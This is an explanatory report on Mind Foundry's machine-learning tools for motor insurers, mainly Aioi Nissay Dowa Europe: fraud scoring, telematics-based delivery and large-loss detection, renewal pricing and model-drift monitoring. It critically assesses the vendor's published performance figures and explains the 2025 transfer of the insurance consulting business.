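# Mind Foundry's AI products for insurers: pricing, claims and fraud

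## What did Mind Foundry sell to insurers, and who owns that work now?

Mind Foundry is a British machine-learning company that two Oxford professors, Stephen Roberts and Maike Osborne (Michael Osborne in older documents), spun out of the university in 2016. Until late 2025 it built models and software that helped motor insurers set prices, handle claims and find fraud. Its main insurance customer was the group around Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance (ANDI), a Japanese insurer that is part of the larger MS&AD group. Most of the documented work was for the UK motor business of ANDI's European subsidiary, Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe (AND-E). ANDI also invested in Mind Foundry and founded a laboratory with it. In November 2025 that laboratory agreed to take over the consulting business that did the insurance work. Mind Foundry now sells to defence and national security customers.

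### How a motor insurer prices, pays and investigates

A motor insurer has to set a price before it knows what a policy will cost. It estimates the cost from how often drivers like the applicant make a claim and how much those claims cost. If comparable drivers make 0.1 claims a year and the average claim costs £4,000, the expected cost is £400 a year. The insurer adds expenses, tax and a margin, and may then adjust the price for commercial reasons, such as how likely the customer is to accept it. Many British drivers buy through price-comparison websites, which show dozens of quotes within seconds. Pricing errors do not cancel out there, because an insurer tends to win the risky drivers whose costs it underestimates and loses the safe drivers whose costs it overestimates.

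Insurers traditionally make the estimate with a generalised linear model (GLM), in which each factor has a visible, fixed effect on the result. For motor insurance, the model usually multiplies a base cost by one number per factor. With a base of £300, a factor of 1.6 for a young driver and 1.2 for the postcode, the expected cost is 300 × 1.6 × 1.2 = £576. Anyone with the table of factors can check the calculation. However, when one factor changes the effect of another, the model captures this only if an actuary adds a term for it. A powerful car may raise the risk far more for a driver of 19 than for one of 50, but a plain GLM applies the same multiplier to both.

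Gradient boosting finds such combinations automatically. It starts with a rough prediction, fits a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's correction to the prediction. It then repeats the process with the new errors, often hundreds of times. The resulting model is often more accurate than a GLM but harder to interpret, because no single number gives the effect of age, which depends on the answers to the other questions across all the trees.

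Both methods can use telematics, which is driving data such as speed, braking, mileage and time of day, sent to the insurer from a car or phone. Telematics shows how each person drives, unlike age and postcode, which describe the group a driver belongs to.

After an accident, a handler in the insurer's claims department checks that the policy covers the event, works out who was at fault, arranges a repair or writes the car off, and deals with any injury claim. The money the insurer pays out on claims is called its indemnity spend. A few very expensive claims, typically for serious injuries, can make up a large part of this spend, so insurers try to recognise these "large losses" early.

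Some claims are exaggerated, staged or invented. Mind Foundry's *AI vs Fraud in the UK and Japan* puts the number of dishonest claims that UK insurers detected in 2022 at 72,600, worth £1.1 billion, with motor claims making up 59% of the total. A handler, a fixed rule or a model can refer a suspicious claim to the fraud team, which keeps some referrals for investigation (retained referrals) and sends the rest back as harmless. A false positive is an honest claim that a model flags as suspicious. False positives waste investigators' time and can delay payment to honest customers, so a model that flags more claims is not necessarily better.

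### Packaged software and bespoke work

Mind Foundry sold its software as the Mind Foundry Platform. Customers built models in one part, Core, and used another, Motion, to monitor, update and audit deployed models. The company called the methods in Motion continuous metalearning, in which a deployed model keeps learning from new cases. In *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection*, a case study on the UK government's website, Mind Foundry described using these methods to identify and prioritise fraudulent insurance claims.

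The insurance products sat on top of this software. Mind Foundry's *Enhanced Pricing* offered a pricing engine in which staff assembled a price formula by drag and drop and connected models from Core, Python or other suppliers' tools. Because the formula could include a non-linear model as one of its fields, an insurer could, at least in principle, keep its GLM and add a gradient-boosted model as another term. For fraud, Mind Foundry's *Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, a product page still online in September 2025, advertised tools to build and run detection models, with checks on bias, privacy and drift (a change, after a model has been trained, in the data or in what the data predict). The company also described Motion there as "system agnostic", meaning that it could govern models built elsewhere.

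The documented projects look more like custom work than packaged software. Mind Foundry reported that it and AND-E used the Platform to develop "a unique solution" for AND-E's pricing from millions of data points in several disconnected sources. AND-E's model for large losses drew on what its own claims experts knew about serious accidents. AND-E's chief executive, Michael Kainzbauer, told the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *Why generative A.I. isn’t ready for ‘high stakes’*, that AND-E also used Mind Foundry's models to turn telematics data into a safety score that drivers could see in a mobile app.

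Mind Foundry's data scientists probably did project work for each use, on a common platform that the company also marketed by itself. ANDI described the business similarly in 2025, as supplying an AI development platform and consulting to support development. No published AND-E project shows an insurer running the pricing engine without Mind Foundry's staff. The projects' results therefore reflect the software, the consultants and AND-E's own data together, and another insurer that licensed only the software could not count on the same results.

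Mind Foundry also served markets other than insurance. Its *A Platform for Responsible AI* advertised Horizon, a forecasting tool for investors and traders, and Launchpad, which let customers share AI tools within their organisation. The company worked for government clients, including in defence, well before it left insurance.

### From investor to owner

The relationship began when Insure The Box, a British telematics insurer that AND-E had bought in 2015, ran a trial project with Mind Foundry that both sides judged a success. ANDI then led a $13.6 million funding round, which it announced on 30 October 2020. According to Insurtech Insights' *Oxford University AI Company Mind Foundry Closes $13.6 Million Series A*, the other investors were four existing backers: the University of Oxford, Oxford Sciences Innovation, Parkwalk Advisors and a smaller Oxford technology fund. The round brought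 Mind Foundry's total funding to $24.4 million. ANDI planned to make the Mind Foundry platform a core part of its digital strategy across its businesses. Its senior managing executive officer, Satoru Tamura, said the insurer had been looking for a partner to develop products across all its operations.

ANDI, AND-E and Mind Foundry then founded a joint laboratory, the Aioi R&D Lab – Oxford (the Lab), as a company on 15 November 2022 and launched it publicly on 21 February 2023. Mind Foundry's *First-of-its-kind lab launches to build AI-powered future of insurance* (2023) describes the partners' research programme, which ranged from telematics and insurance for self-driving cars to climate and ageing. The University of Oxford's *Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues* lists an advisory board of Oxford professors, including Mind Foundry's two founders. ANDI and AND-E also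 put more money into Mind Foundry at the time of the launch. They told Kahn it was "a significant investment" but declined to give the amount. Later in 2023 Mind Foundry raised another $22 million in a second funding round.

Some of the Lab's later work had little to do with pricing or claims. Its projects in Japan included algorithms that detect signs of cognitive decline in drivers and a tool that helps local governments inspect bridges.

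On 30 November 2025 the Lab and Mind Foundry agreed that the Lab would take over the consulting business. ANDI announced the deal on 9 December in a Japanese release, *英国パートナー会社 Mind Foundry 社の AI 開発コンサルティング事業を譲り受け* (2025). It explained that research alone was no longer enough and that it wanted one place that could plan, develop, install and sell AI products. Roberts and Osborne were to join the Lab's board of directors.

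The two published accounts of the deal differ on who owns the software. In the English announcement, contracts and intellectual property pass into AND-E's ownership (the fullest English text is *Deals*, on the trade site Insurance Edge). Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance's Japanese release lists what the Lab would receive as the staff engaged in the joint research, rights to the systems needed for further development and maintenance, and a licence to keep using software whose intellectual property belongs to Mind Foundry. The Japanese release is the better guide because it is more specific and comes from the buyer's parent. On that reading, Mind Foundry kept the underlying software and the Lab may continue to use it. The English wording may refer to work made specially for AND-E, but neither text makes this clear.

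Neither announcement gives a price or a completion date. ANDI's English headline of 9 December, in Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance's *Press Releases*, uses the word "acquires" for the Lab's purchase of the business, but the announcements mention only an agreement. The transfer has probably been completed, since Mind Foundry had removed insurance from its home page by August 2026. The sale covered only the insurance business, not the whole company, and ANDI announced no change to its shareholding in Mind Foundry. ANDI plans to merge with Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, another MS&AD company, around April 2027, and the merged insurer is to keep using the Lab.

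### Are Motion and the pricing engine still on sale?

Mind Foundry no longer advertises either of them. In August 2026 its home page, *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, offered two products: SENTRY, which combines data from several sensors into one picture of a battlefield, and NIGHTINGALE, which helps specialists pick out threats from acoustic signals. *Mind Foundry*, the company's entry with the British defence trade body ADS Group, lists the same two. The home page still presents continuous metalearning as a general principle, now with military uses.

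The Lab is the only plausible remaining supplier of Motion and the pricing engine. It has the staff and the right to keep using the software, and the English announcement promised "full continuity" of capabilities and contracts, so AND-E probably still runs models that came out of this work. But neither announcement names the two products or mentions offering them to insurers outside the group. ANDI wants the Lab to sell what it develops, but it is unclear whether that includes these products.

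### The customers, and what they stood to gain

Three insurers appear by name as users of Mind Foundry's work, and all three belong to the same group:

| Insurer | Place in the group | Documented work |
|---|---|---|
| ANDI | Japanese parent | Fraud detection; research through the Lab |
| AND-E | European subsidiary, with a UK motor business | Pricing, fraud detection, large losses, driving score |
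| Insure The Box | UK telematics insurer, part of AND-E | Trial project before the 2020 investment |

Mind Foundry's marketing suggested a wider clientele. *Mind Foundry*, a company profile in Insurance Post, says that "insurers rely on Mind Foundry" but names none. On its insurance page, the company quoted only one customer, AND-E's UK claims director Greg Cole. On its page for Motion, it quoted Nika Lee, who is listed in a joint brochure as AND-E's UK chief underwriting officer. Other insurers may have bought from Mind Foundry, since suppliers cannot always name their clients, but if so, none has given a public account of how it went.

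AND-E was well placed to measure the products' performance because it had the claims, the prices and the fraud team's decisions. But its parent owned part of Mind Foundry, so AND-E's praise could raise the value of its parent's shares. Kainzbauer spoke of better customer retention and fraud detection in the same week that the Lab opened and the new investment became public. The latest figures for savings on claims and for fraud detection appeared in the announcement of the 2025 purchase. The figures may be right, but nobody without a stake in the company has vouched for any of them.

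ANDI's group tried the software, then invested, then founded a laboratory, and after five years took on a team of more than 20 researchers. It would have had little reason to continue if it had found the models useless. This is decent evidence that ANDI valued the people and their skills, but much weaker evidence that it valued any particular product, since the Lab also worked on bridges and biodiversity and ANDI has not disclosed what it paid.

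Because Mind Foundry has only one group of customers, there is no second insurer to compare, so it is also hard to separate the effect of its models from the effect of AND-E's own data and staff. This would be true even if ANDI had never bought a share. Cole credited both, and said AND-E's knowledge of serious accidents was "critical" to the success of the large-loss model.

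## How did the fraud, claims and pricing tools work, and what did they achieve?

AND-E's UK motor business began using Mind Foundry's fraud tool in 2022. The tool scored each incoming claim by how likely it was to be fraudulent, and investigators started with the highest scores. AND-E reported that it then detected more than twice as much fraud while its staff looked at far fewer claims. Both changes are probably real, but their size is uncertain because neither company has published the number of claims behind them. Mind Foundry also built tools to find overcharging repair shops, undeclared delivery driving and dangerous drivers, and another to set renewal prices.

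### A claim's path through the fraud tool

AND-E's earlier system used fixed rules to refer suspicious claims. One rule might, for example, refer every claim made within two weeks of a policy's start. Mind Foundry's *Reducing the Cost of Fraudulent Claims with Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe* credits the old system with saving many hours, but the system still sent many cases to staff, and its performance declined as fraudsters changed their methods. AND-E's UK claims director, Greg Cole, complained that staff could no longer understand its output. Fixed rules are usually easy to read, so the practical problem seems to have been that investigators could not tell which flagged claims to open first.

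The new model learned from past cases instead. Mind Foundry trained it on more than seven years of data, including over 20 million unstructured documents (text and scans that don't fit into database fields), handwritten notes and records of earlier claims. AND-E's fraud specialists and Mind Foundry's engineers chose the features, or pieces of information, that the model uses. These included phone numbers and vehicle registrations, which can expose a fraud ring. If three apparently unrelated claims share a phone number, each looks more suspicious.

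The model combined each new claim's features into a fraud score. Mind Foundry designed its continuous-learning software for models that score cases in batches, for instance hourly or daily, so a new claim probably waited for the next run. A dashboard then ranked claims by their likelihood of fraud and showed reasons for each score, which Phil Norris, AND-E's chief product innovation officer, called a key feature. Investigators could search for similar claims and find supporting evidence and earlier notes in one place, whereas AND-E had previously used several separate tools. The investigator then decided whether to pursue the case. Tadeo Corradi, a Mind Foundry engineer who helped build the tool, said that it was "impossible to replace the human expert".

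An insurer using such a model has to choose how high a score must be before a claim goes to the fraud team. KPMG (2026) describes this choice as a primary challenge, because the insurer has to balance catching fraud against the number of cases its investigators can handle. A lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest customers.

The model also used national databases in which insurers share information about fraud, and AND-E sent results back to those databases. Correct results help other insurers, but if AND-E shared a mistaken suspicion before an investigator had confirmed the fraud, another insurer could also suspect an honest customer.

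### How large was the improvement?

The two companies agree on the rise in fraud detection but differ on other results, including the share of referrals that the fraud team retained. Mind Foundry's *Bringing AI to AND-E UK*, a report on a joint webinar, states that this share rose from 2% to 18%, which Mind Foundry elsewhere called an 800% increase. AND-E gave an increase of 500% in its own announcement, which appears in Insurance Edge's *AND-E Working With Partners on Fraud Detection, Utilising AI* (2024), and repeated that figure when the Lab agreed to buy the consulting business in 2025.

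| Measure | Mind Foundry's figures | AND-E's figures, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated referrals retained | Up 800% (from 2% to 18%) | Up 500% |
| Fraud detection | Up 120% | Up 120% |
| False positives | Down by over 50% | Not given |
| Savings | 2% of capped indemnity spend in 2022, 4% in 2023 | 2% of capped third-party indemnity spend (2024); 2% of "overall claims costs" (2025) |

From the same starting point of 2%, a 500% increase would mean the team retained 12% of referrals. AND-E's figure may cover a longer period, or it may count referrals rather than their share of the total. Jan Martin, AND-E's head of third-party claims, gave the 800% figure in Mind Foundry's article and also speaks for AND-E in the announcement that gives 500%. The 500% figure is safer to use because AND-E held the records and was still using that figure in 2025.

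The savings on capped third-party indemnity spend are harder to reconcile. The term probably means payments to other people involved in an accident, with each claim counted only up to a limit so that a few huge injury claims don't distort the total. Mind Foundry dated the 2% saving to 2022 and expected 4% for 2023, and Martin later reported the 4%. But in October 2024 AND-E gave its saving for "the past year" as 2%. Either the saving had halved or AND-E reused an old figure.

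By December 2025, the 2% reduction was described as applying to overall claims costs rather than capped third-party spend, which is a larger claim. If an insurer spent £100 million on claims, including £60 million of capped third-party spend, it would save £2 million under the 2025 wording and £1.2 million under the 2024 wording. The 2025 wording is probably a loose summary of the 2024 announcement, so the narrower reading is better.

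The figures for referrals, detection and false positives are consistent. Suppose the old system referred 1,000 claims and the fraud team retained 20, or 2%. The other 980 were false positives. A 120% rise in detection means 2.2 times as many cases, so the team now retains 44. If those 44 are 18% of referrals, there are about 244 referrals, and false positives have fallen from 980 to 200. AND-E's lower figure of 12% would mean about 367 referrals and 323 false positives. Both results agree with Martin's statement that false positives fell by over half. On these numbers, staff benefited mostly from having fewer claims to read.

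A retained referral is only a case that the team thinks worth investigating, but the example treats every retained referral as detected fraud and every other referral as honest. Investigators may also keep more cases when they see a high score with convincing reasons beside it. The number of frauds they eventually proved would be a better measure, but neither company has given it.

Cole said the 120% improvement came "within the first month of adoption". A month is a short time to confirm fraud, and the first month may have been unusually good because a new model can find suspicious open claims that the old system had missed. AND-E repeated the 120% figure in 2024 and 2025, so it was probably still quoting the original result.

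The published results also give no estimate of the fraud that the model missed, which would have required AND-E to investigate a random sample of claims with low scores. The companies, which both stood to gain from good results, did not describe a control group, such as claims that AND-E continued to handle under the old rules. Without one, it is difficult to separate the model's effect from that of better data or a reorganised team. A general rise in fraud is a less likely explanation for the 120% improvement. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025), UK insurers detected 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, including 51,700 motor claims, and the total was only 12% higher than in 2023.

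### Repair shops and storm damage in Japan

ANDI faced a different kind of fraud in Japan, where a large used-car company had been inflating repair bills. On 5 December 2023, ANDI began using a system that scored repair shops rather than individual claims. Mind Foundry and the Lab had trained its model on 4.2 million pieces of repair-estimate data. Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance's *保険金の不正請求を検知する「ＡＩ不正検知システム」を開発* (2023) explains that the system compared each shop's billing pattern with that of shops under no suspicion and with a pattern built from estimates ANDI had already found to be fraudulent. The first comparison matters because a shop may overcharge in a way that does not resemble any earlier case.

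A high score led to closer checks. ANDI could review repairs it had already agreed with the shop, inspect more cars in person, and ask the shop to preserve evidence before starting work. The system also displayed the reasons for each score, so inspectors knew what to look for at that shop. Scoring a whole shop can reveal a pattern of small overcharges, each too minor to stand out on its own bill. The score can also mislead if an honest shop has unusual bills because it specialises in expensive cars.

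In August 2024 ANDI introduced a similar system for home repair claims. After typhoons and other disasters, some firms in Japan offer to repair a house and help the owner claim on insurance, then charge excessive fees. They may press the owner to exaggerate the damage, and charge a cancellation fee if the insurer rejects the claim. The customer making the claim may therefore also be a victim of the fraud. Mind Foundry cites a rise in complaints to Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center, from 111 in 2010 to 5,359 in 2020.

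Mind Foundry trained this model on past claims labelled fraudulent or not fraudulent. The prototype took four months, and finishing the model took another two. Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance's *住宅修理等に関するトラブル懸念事案を早期に検知する「ＡＩ検知システム」を開発* (2024) describes how staff checked claims with high scores and passed those that probably involved a predatory firm to a specialist support centre, which ANDI had opened in 2022. The aim was to reach customers early enough to protect them.

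ANDI has not reported how much fraud either Japanese system found. It won two industry awards for the repair-shop system in July 2024, but Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance's *「Insurance Asia Awards 2024」で 2 部門を受賞* (2024) attributes them to the system's pioneering approach and gives no performance figures. ANDI also used other suppliers' tools. It had been using fraud detection software from a French company since May 2020, according to Shift Technology's *新たな不正検知の機能や手法を取り入れた高精度の不正検知を実現*. Asia Insurance Review's *Japan* (2026) reported in August that ANDI and Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance had introduced a tool for spotting manipulated images, developed jointly with the firm Tech Union. Any future figure for ANDI's fraud savings would therefore need to be split among several systems.

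### Finding undeclared delivery drivers

Insure The Box, AND-E's telematics brand for young and new drivers, sold private motor policies that did not cover commercial deliveries. A customer who delivered takeaway meals without declaring it could find the policy invalid after an accident. Mind Foundry built a model to recognise delivery driving from telematics data, but very few customers had declared such work, so the model had few known examples to learn from. Underwriters therefore marked each case in the first model's output as right or wrong, and Mind Foundry used their answers to refine the model. The tool also showed which moments of a trip had most influenced its conclusion.

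In the first 30 days, the model identified 40,000 delivery trips and more than 100 policyholders whose driving was at least half deliveries. The webinar report gives an accuracy of 99.4% on the 1,071 cases that underwriters reviewed, which were the top 0.9% of the ranking. That implies roughly six mistakes among the reviewed cases and about 119,000 cases in all. Mind Foundry's *Unlocking telematics data with Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe* calls the 99.4% "precision", the share of flagged cases that are correct, which is the better term because the underwriters reviewed only the cases the model ranked most likely to be deliveries. The webinar report also gives an average precision of over 95%, while Mind Foundry's *Rethink the way insurance providers understand their customers* gives "over 90%".

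High accuracy at the top of a ranking doesn't show how many real deliveries the model missed. If the 119,000 cases contained 1,100 real deliveries, the 1,065 correct cases at the top would be 97% of them. If there were 5,000 real deliveries, the same 1,065 would be only 21%, and the other 3,935 would be further down the ranking, where nobody had looked. The accuracy on the reviewed cases would be 99.4% either way. To estimate how many deliveries the model missed, the underwriters would have had to review a random sample from the rest of the ranking. If each of the 1,071 cases was a single trip, they may also have checked only a small part of the 40,000 trips.

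The model also picked out a group whose driving resembled delivery work but was distinct from it. Underwriters found that these were care workers, who drove from one patient's home to the next. Brian Mullins, then Mind Foundry's chief executive, presented this as an example of people and AI learning from each other. The review was also necessary because the model could separate the two driving patterns but could not identify the work behind them. An automatic rule might have wrongly flagged the care workers as food delivery drivers.

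Cole said AND-E could use the findings to encourage customers to arrange the right cover. The detector has since lost its original source of data because Insure The Box stopped offering policies and renewals as of 1 December 2024, according to Insurance Post's *Insurethebox ceases offering renewals or policies*.

### Predicting serious accidents

AND-E also used driving data to look for customers likely to cause a large loss, which it defined as a claim of over £50,000. The tool scored drivers before any accident. Mind Foundry's *Predicting and Preventing Large Loss with Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe* describes how the tool combined data on speeding and braking with the accident record of the roads a person used. It also accounted for how well the driver knew the road, because AND-E's data showed that people were more likely to crash on familiar roads in some circumstances. Separate models handled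 the different types of data, and the tool merged their results into one risk score.

Mind Foundry reported that the riskiest 5% of drivers accounted for 50% of large losses. This is impressive if the model identified those drivers in advance, but Mind Foundry did not say which accidents it used for the test, and a model can easily rank drivers well on accidents it has already learned from. Even with a good ranking, most drivers in the riskiest group would have no large loss in a given year. If 100,000 drivers cause 100 large losses a year, the riskiest 5,000 would cause 50 of them, or one for every 100 drivers in the group.

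This makes the score more suitable for safety advice than for cancelling policies, and AND-E used it to choose whom to contact in safety campaigns. Mind Foundry estimated that preventing large losses saved over £2 million a year. That would be 40 accidents at £50,000 each, or far fewer if they involved severe injuries. Prevented accidents can't be observed, so the estimate depends on a comparison with similar drivers who received no advice, which the case study does not describe.

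### Setting the renewal price

Mind Foundry's pricing engine let staff add a machine-learning model's output to an ordinary GLM formula. The young driver in the earlier example had an expected cost of £576. If a telematics model rated this driver 10% safer than others of the same age and area, a pricing manager could add a further factor of 0.9, which would lower the expected cost to £518.40. The formula stays readable, but staff can explain the 0.9 only as well as they can explain the telematics model.

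For renewals, Mind Foundry's *Enhancing pricing models with Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe* describes a model that combined past renewal offers, including the price and whether the customer accepted, with the true cost of those customers to AND-E and estimates of competitors' prices. An insurer can use such data to predict both what a customer will cost and how likely that customer is to stay at a given price. It can then compare possible prices by their expected margin:

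expected margin = probability of renewal × (price − expected cost)

The following numbers are an illustration and not Mind Foundry's published method. They assume an expected cost of £400.

| Renewal price | Probability of renewal | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| £450 | 80% | £40 |
| £500 | 60% | £60 |
| £550 | 30% | £45 |

The middle price is best because the cheapest offer earns little from each customer and the most expensive loses too many customers. The best price depends heavily on the cost estimate. If the true cost were £460, the three margins would be −£8, £24 and £27, and the highest price would be best. UK rules also limit what an insurer may charge at renewal, so it cannot always choose the price with the highest margin.

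Predicting how customers respond to price is difficult because past data shows how each customer responded to only one offer. If an insurer charged its riskiest customers the most, and they stayed because other insurers charged even more, a model could wrongly predict that high prices do not drive people away. Estimates of competitors' prices help correct this error, and small random changes in price would help more. AND-E's analysts could test new pricing strategies with the tool, but Mind Foundry did not describe any such tests.

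Mind Foundry reported that better risk estimates for renewals led AND-E to keep 1–2% more of its best customers. Neither company defined "best" or gave the period. If 80% of these customers had renewed before, the rate would have risen to 80.8–81.6%, or to 81–82% if the figure means percentage points. Mind Foundry argued that renewing customers are worth more than new ones because the insurer already knows their risk. But AND-E could also have kept more of them by lowering their prices, so the figure does not show whether its renewals became more profitable.

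## How were models monitored and updated after they went live?

Mind Foundry used Motion to check deployed models for drift, update them with new cases and keep a record of each version. It did this for AND-E's UK fraud model and reported that continuous learning increased the value the model created in 2023 by 52%. Updating a fraud model very probably helps, because fraudsters change their methods, but the 52% compares the model with a copy that was never updated. Mind Foundry did not make clear whether a person approved each update, or how the model could learn about fraud in claims that nobody investigated.

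### Why a working model gets worse

A model learns from past claims, so it works best when new claims resemble them. Mind Foundry's *What makes a machine learning model trustworthy?* (2023) describes several ways new claims can come to differ, such as a change in the mix of claims. If an insurer starts to cover many more electric cars, expensive battery repairs become common. The model has seen few of these repairs, so it may flag honest customers for fraud even though the repairs are no more suspicious than before.

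The signs of fraud can also change, even if the mix of claims stays the same. For example, a fraud ring might realise that a shared phone number attracts attention and start using a new number for each claim. Incoming claims would look much the same, but the model would lose one of its best clues. The insurer can confirm such a change only when it learns which claims were fraudulent, and Mind Foundry's *What is Continuously Learning AI?* says that suspected fraud cases may take years to finalise.

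The overall fraud rate may also change, for instance in a recession. The model might still rank claims in the right order, but a score that used to mean a 10% chance of fraud might now mean 15%.

Checking models by hand takes a lot of work. Selim Cavanagh, Mind Foundry's director of insurance, said in the company's *The Puzzle of Scaling AI in Insurance* that UK insurers typically used hundreds of models for pricing alone. AND-E's Greg Cole said that in-house data scientists could spend half their time on governance, including retraining models and checking how well they performed.

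### Where the 91% figure comes from

To market Motion, Mind Foundry stated on the product's page that "91% of models decay after the first year". It added in its article on fraud that this was "mainly due to new data".

The source is probably *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, a 2022 paper in *Scientific Reports*. Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common types of model, including gradient boosting, on 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. The data covered the weather in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. None of it came from insurance. The models also predicted quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, whereas a fraud model estimates whether a claim is fraudulent.

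For each combination, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. They trained a model on one year of data, let a random amount of time pass, and then compared its error on new data with its original error:

relative error = mean squared error later ÷ mean squared error at the start

A result of 2 means the average squared error has doubled. The "first year" in Mind Foundry's version may be a misreading, since the training data covered one year. Vela and colleagues tested models of many ages, and some were still almost as accurate after several years.

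The researchers also disagreed with Mind Foundry about why models fail. They chose data without abrupt changes and concluded that drift alone could not explain the failures. In one case, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. An alarm triggered only by changes in the data could miss such a failure, so the researchers recommended measuring a model's errors as often as possible. This is difficult in fraud detection because the correct answers arrive late.

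Fraud models may well decay faster than weather models, because fraudsters try to avoid detection. But the 91% figure is not evidence of how many fraud models decay or how quickly.

### How drift detection works

In its case study on the UK government's website, *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection*, Mind Foundry credited Motion with "state-of-the-art drift detection techniques" but named none. Elsewhere it mentioned statistical tests on the input data and on prediction errors. The OECD's online *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the case study beside an academic method for finding when a stream of data changes, but this does not establish that Motion used the method.

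A standard test is the population stability index (PSI), which banks commonly use for credit-scoring models. It sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share of recent cases with its share of the training data:

PSI = the sum, over all groups, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose one type of claim grows from 10% to 25% of the total:

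| Group | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing claim type | 10% | 25% | 0.15 × ln(2.5) ≈ 0.137 |
| All other claims | 90% | 75% | −0.15 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.027 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | ≈ 0.16 |

By a common rule of thumb, a result below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate shift, and anything higher means a significant shift, so the 0.16 here is moderate.

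The rule of thumb ignores the number of claims, so it can cause false alarms. In a batch of 20 claims, the same shift means 5 claims of this type instead of 2. An insurer that checked 20 claims a day would see 5 or more about once every three weeks by chance. With 20,000 claims, a shift of this size would almost certainly be real.

The index is useful because it does not require outcomes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that banks use such measures to check a scorecard, to some extent, before they know who has repaid. But because the index does not use outcomes, it cannot detect a change in what fraud looks like. If the ring with the new phone numbers files the same types of claim as before, an index based on claim types stays at zero.

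Once some outcomes are available, it helps to break the results down by type of claim, as Mind Foundry's *How Machine Learning Models Fail* recommends. Suppose a model is right about 96% of ordinary claims but only 50% of a new type. If the new type makes up 50 of 1,000 claims, overall accuracy is still 93.7%, which may not worry anyone.

### Learning a new pattern from a few cases

When a new kind of fraud appears, an insurer may have only a few confirmed examples. Mind Foundry wrote in the government-hosted case study that models traditionally need hundreds or thousands of labelled examples to learn a new pattern. Motion used few-shot learning, which needs far fewer because the model reuses what it learned from related tasks.

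Mind Foundry (2023) illustrated the idea with its delivery-driving detector. A model that recognises delivery trips has already learned to describe a journey by features such as stops and speed. The company argued that the model could learn to recognise another kind of driving, such as driving under the influence, from a few targeted examples. The article reports no test of this.

The same article acknowledged that learning from limited data can aggravate the harm from incorrect or deliberately "poisoned" labels. One wrong label among 1,000 makes little difference, but if a model has only five examples of a new pattern, one wrong label is a fifth of its data on that pattern. If an investigator mistakenly marked an honest claim as suspicious, the model could therefore quickly start flagging similar honest claims.

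### Fairness checks and version records

Motion repeated fairness and bias checks on deployed models and showed the importance of each feature in every version. Both are useful because a model that passes a fairness test at launch can fail it after an update. In the hospital data that Vela and colleagues studied, a patient's gender could increase the predicted delay, reduce it or have no effect, depending on when they trained the model.

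Mind Foundry overstated what Motion can do when it wrote that the software "guarantees" that a model still meets its fairness metrics in use. Software can detect that a metric has fallen below a limit, but someone has to choose the metric and the limit and decide how to correct the model. The company pointed out in its 2023 article on trustworthy models that some definitions of fairness conflict, so a model may be unable to satisfy all of them.

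Motion also kept a central history of each model and the data behind it. This is especially useful for a model that changes often, because if a customer complains in June about a claim the model flagged in March, the insurer needs to examine the March version. Mind Foundry's *Why AI Governance Matters in the Fight against Insurance Fraud* argues that an insurer must be able to find out exactly which data the model used, partly because a false allegation of fraud can have legal consequences.

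### Did continuous learning add 52%?

AND-E's team had a performance dashboard that compared the live fraud model with a simulation of the same model without updates. Mind Foundry reported that in 2023 continuous learning produced "a 52% increase in value creation" over 12 months, and expected some increase to continue in 2024.

Comparing the updated model with the static one is better than comparing the new tool with the old rules. Both versions of the model face the same claims, so a general rise in fraud or a reorganised team would not by itself explain the gap. The result suggests that the updates were useful to AND-E, but its size is harder to interpret because Mind Foundry did not define "value". If "value" meant the 4% saving on capped third-party spend that the company reported for 2023, the static model would have saved about 2.6%.

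Missing outcomes can also skew a simulation of this kind. The static model would have chosen some claims that the live model ranked lower, and if investigators never opened them, nobody knows how many were fraudulent. Suppose each model picks 100 claims. They agree on 60, which contain 30 frauds, and the live model's other 40 contain 16 more. If the simulation counts the static model's other 40 as honest, the live model finds 53% more fraud (46 cases against 30). If those 40 actually contained 10 frauds, the advantage would be only 15% (46 against 40). Mind Foundry did not explain how its simulation handled uninvestigated claims.

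Using a static model as the baseline also makes continuous learning look better. An insurer that did not buy Motion could still retrain its model every three or six months, which would probably capture part of the same benefit. A buyer would want to know how much Motion added to scheduled retraining, after subtracting its cost, and this can't be worked out from the published figure.

### Real-time detection and automatic updates

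Mind Foundry's descriptions of Motion were not always consistent. In the case study, the company limited continuous metalearning to batch scoring and said that extending it would take more research. But *Gain an edge, and improve upon it day after day*, the company's page for the fraud product, advertised "real-time fraud detection" alongside continuous metalearning. The two descriptions seem to date from about the same time, since the case study came out by September 2023 and the fraud page still listed the 2023 savings as a forecast.

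The company may have meant that an hourly batch was close enough to real time, or that a fixed version scored claims immediately and learned from them later. The difference hardly matters for fraud, since an investigation takes much longer than an hour, but it matters more for pricing. An insurer can calculate renewal prices overnight because it knows when each policy ends, but a price-comparison website needs a new customer's quote within seconds.

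More importantly, Mind Foundry gave inconsistent accounts of what happened after Motion detected a new trend. One version of its product page promised "automatic updates", as did the case study, but another version, Mind Foundry's *Motion*, promised "automatic alerts". An alert leaves the decision to a person, whereas an automatic update can change how the insurer treats customers before anyone has looked at it. The version that promised alerts also said the fraud model needed "no manual retraining", so both versions may describe the same product. Perhaps Motion prepared each new version of the model automatically and a person then approved it, but Mind Foundry did not say so.

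Vela and colleagues list several risks of automatic retraining, including "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. A fraud model retrained on this year's scams, for example, could stop recognising last year's. Vela and colleagues also note that many high-risk industries, such as healthcare, have preferred to avoid automated retraining.

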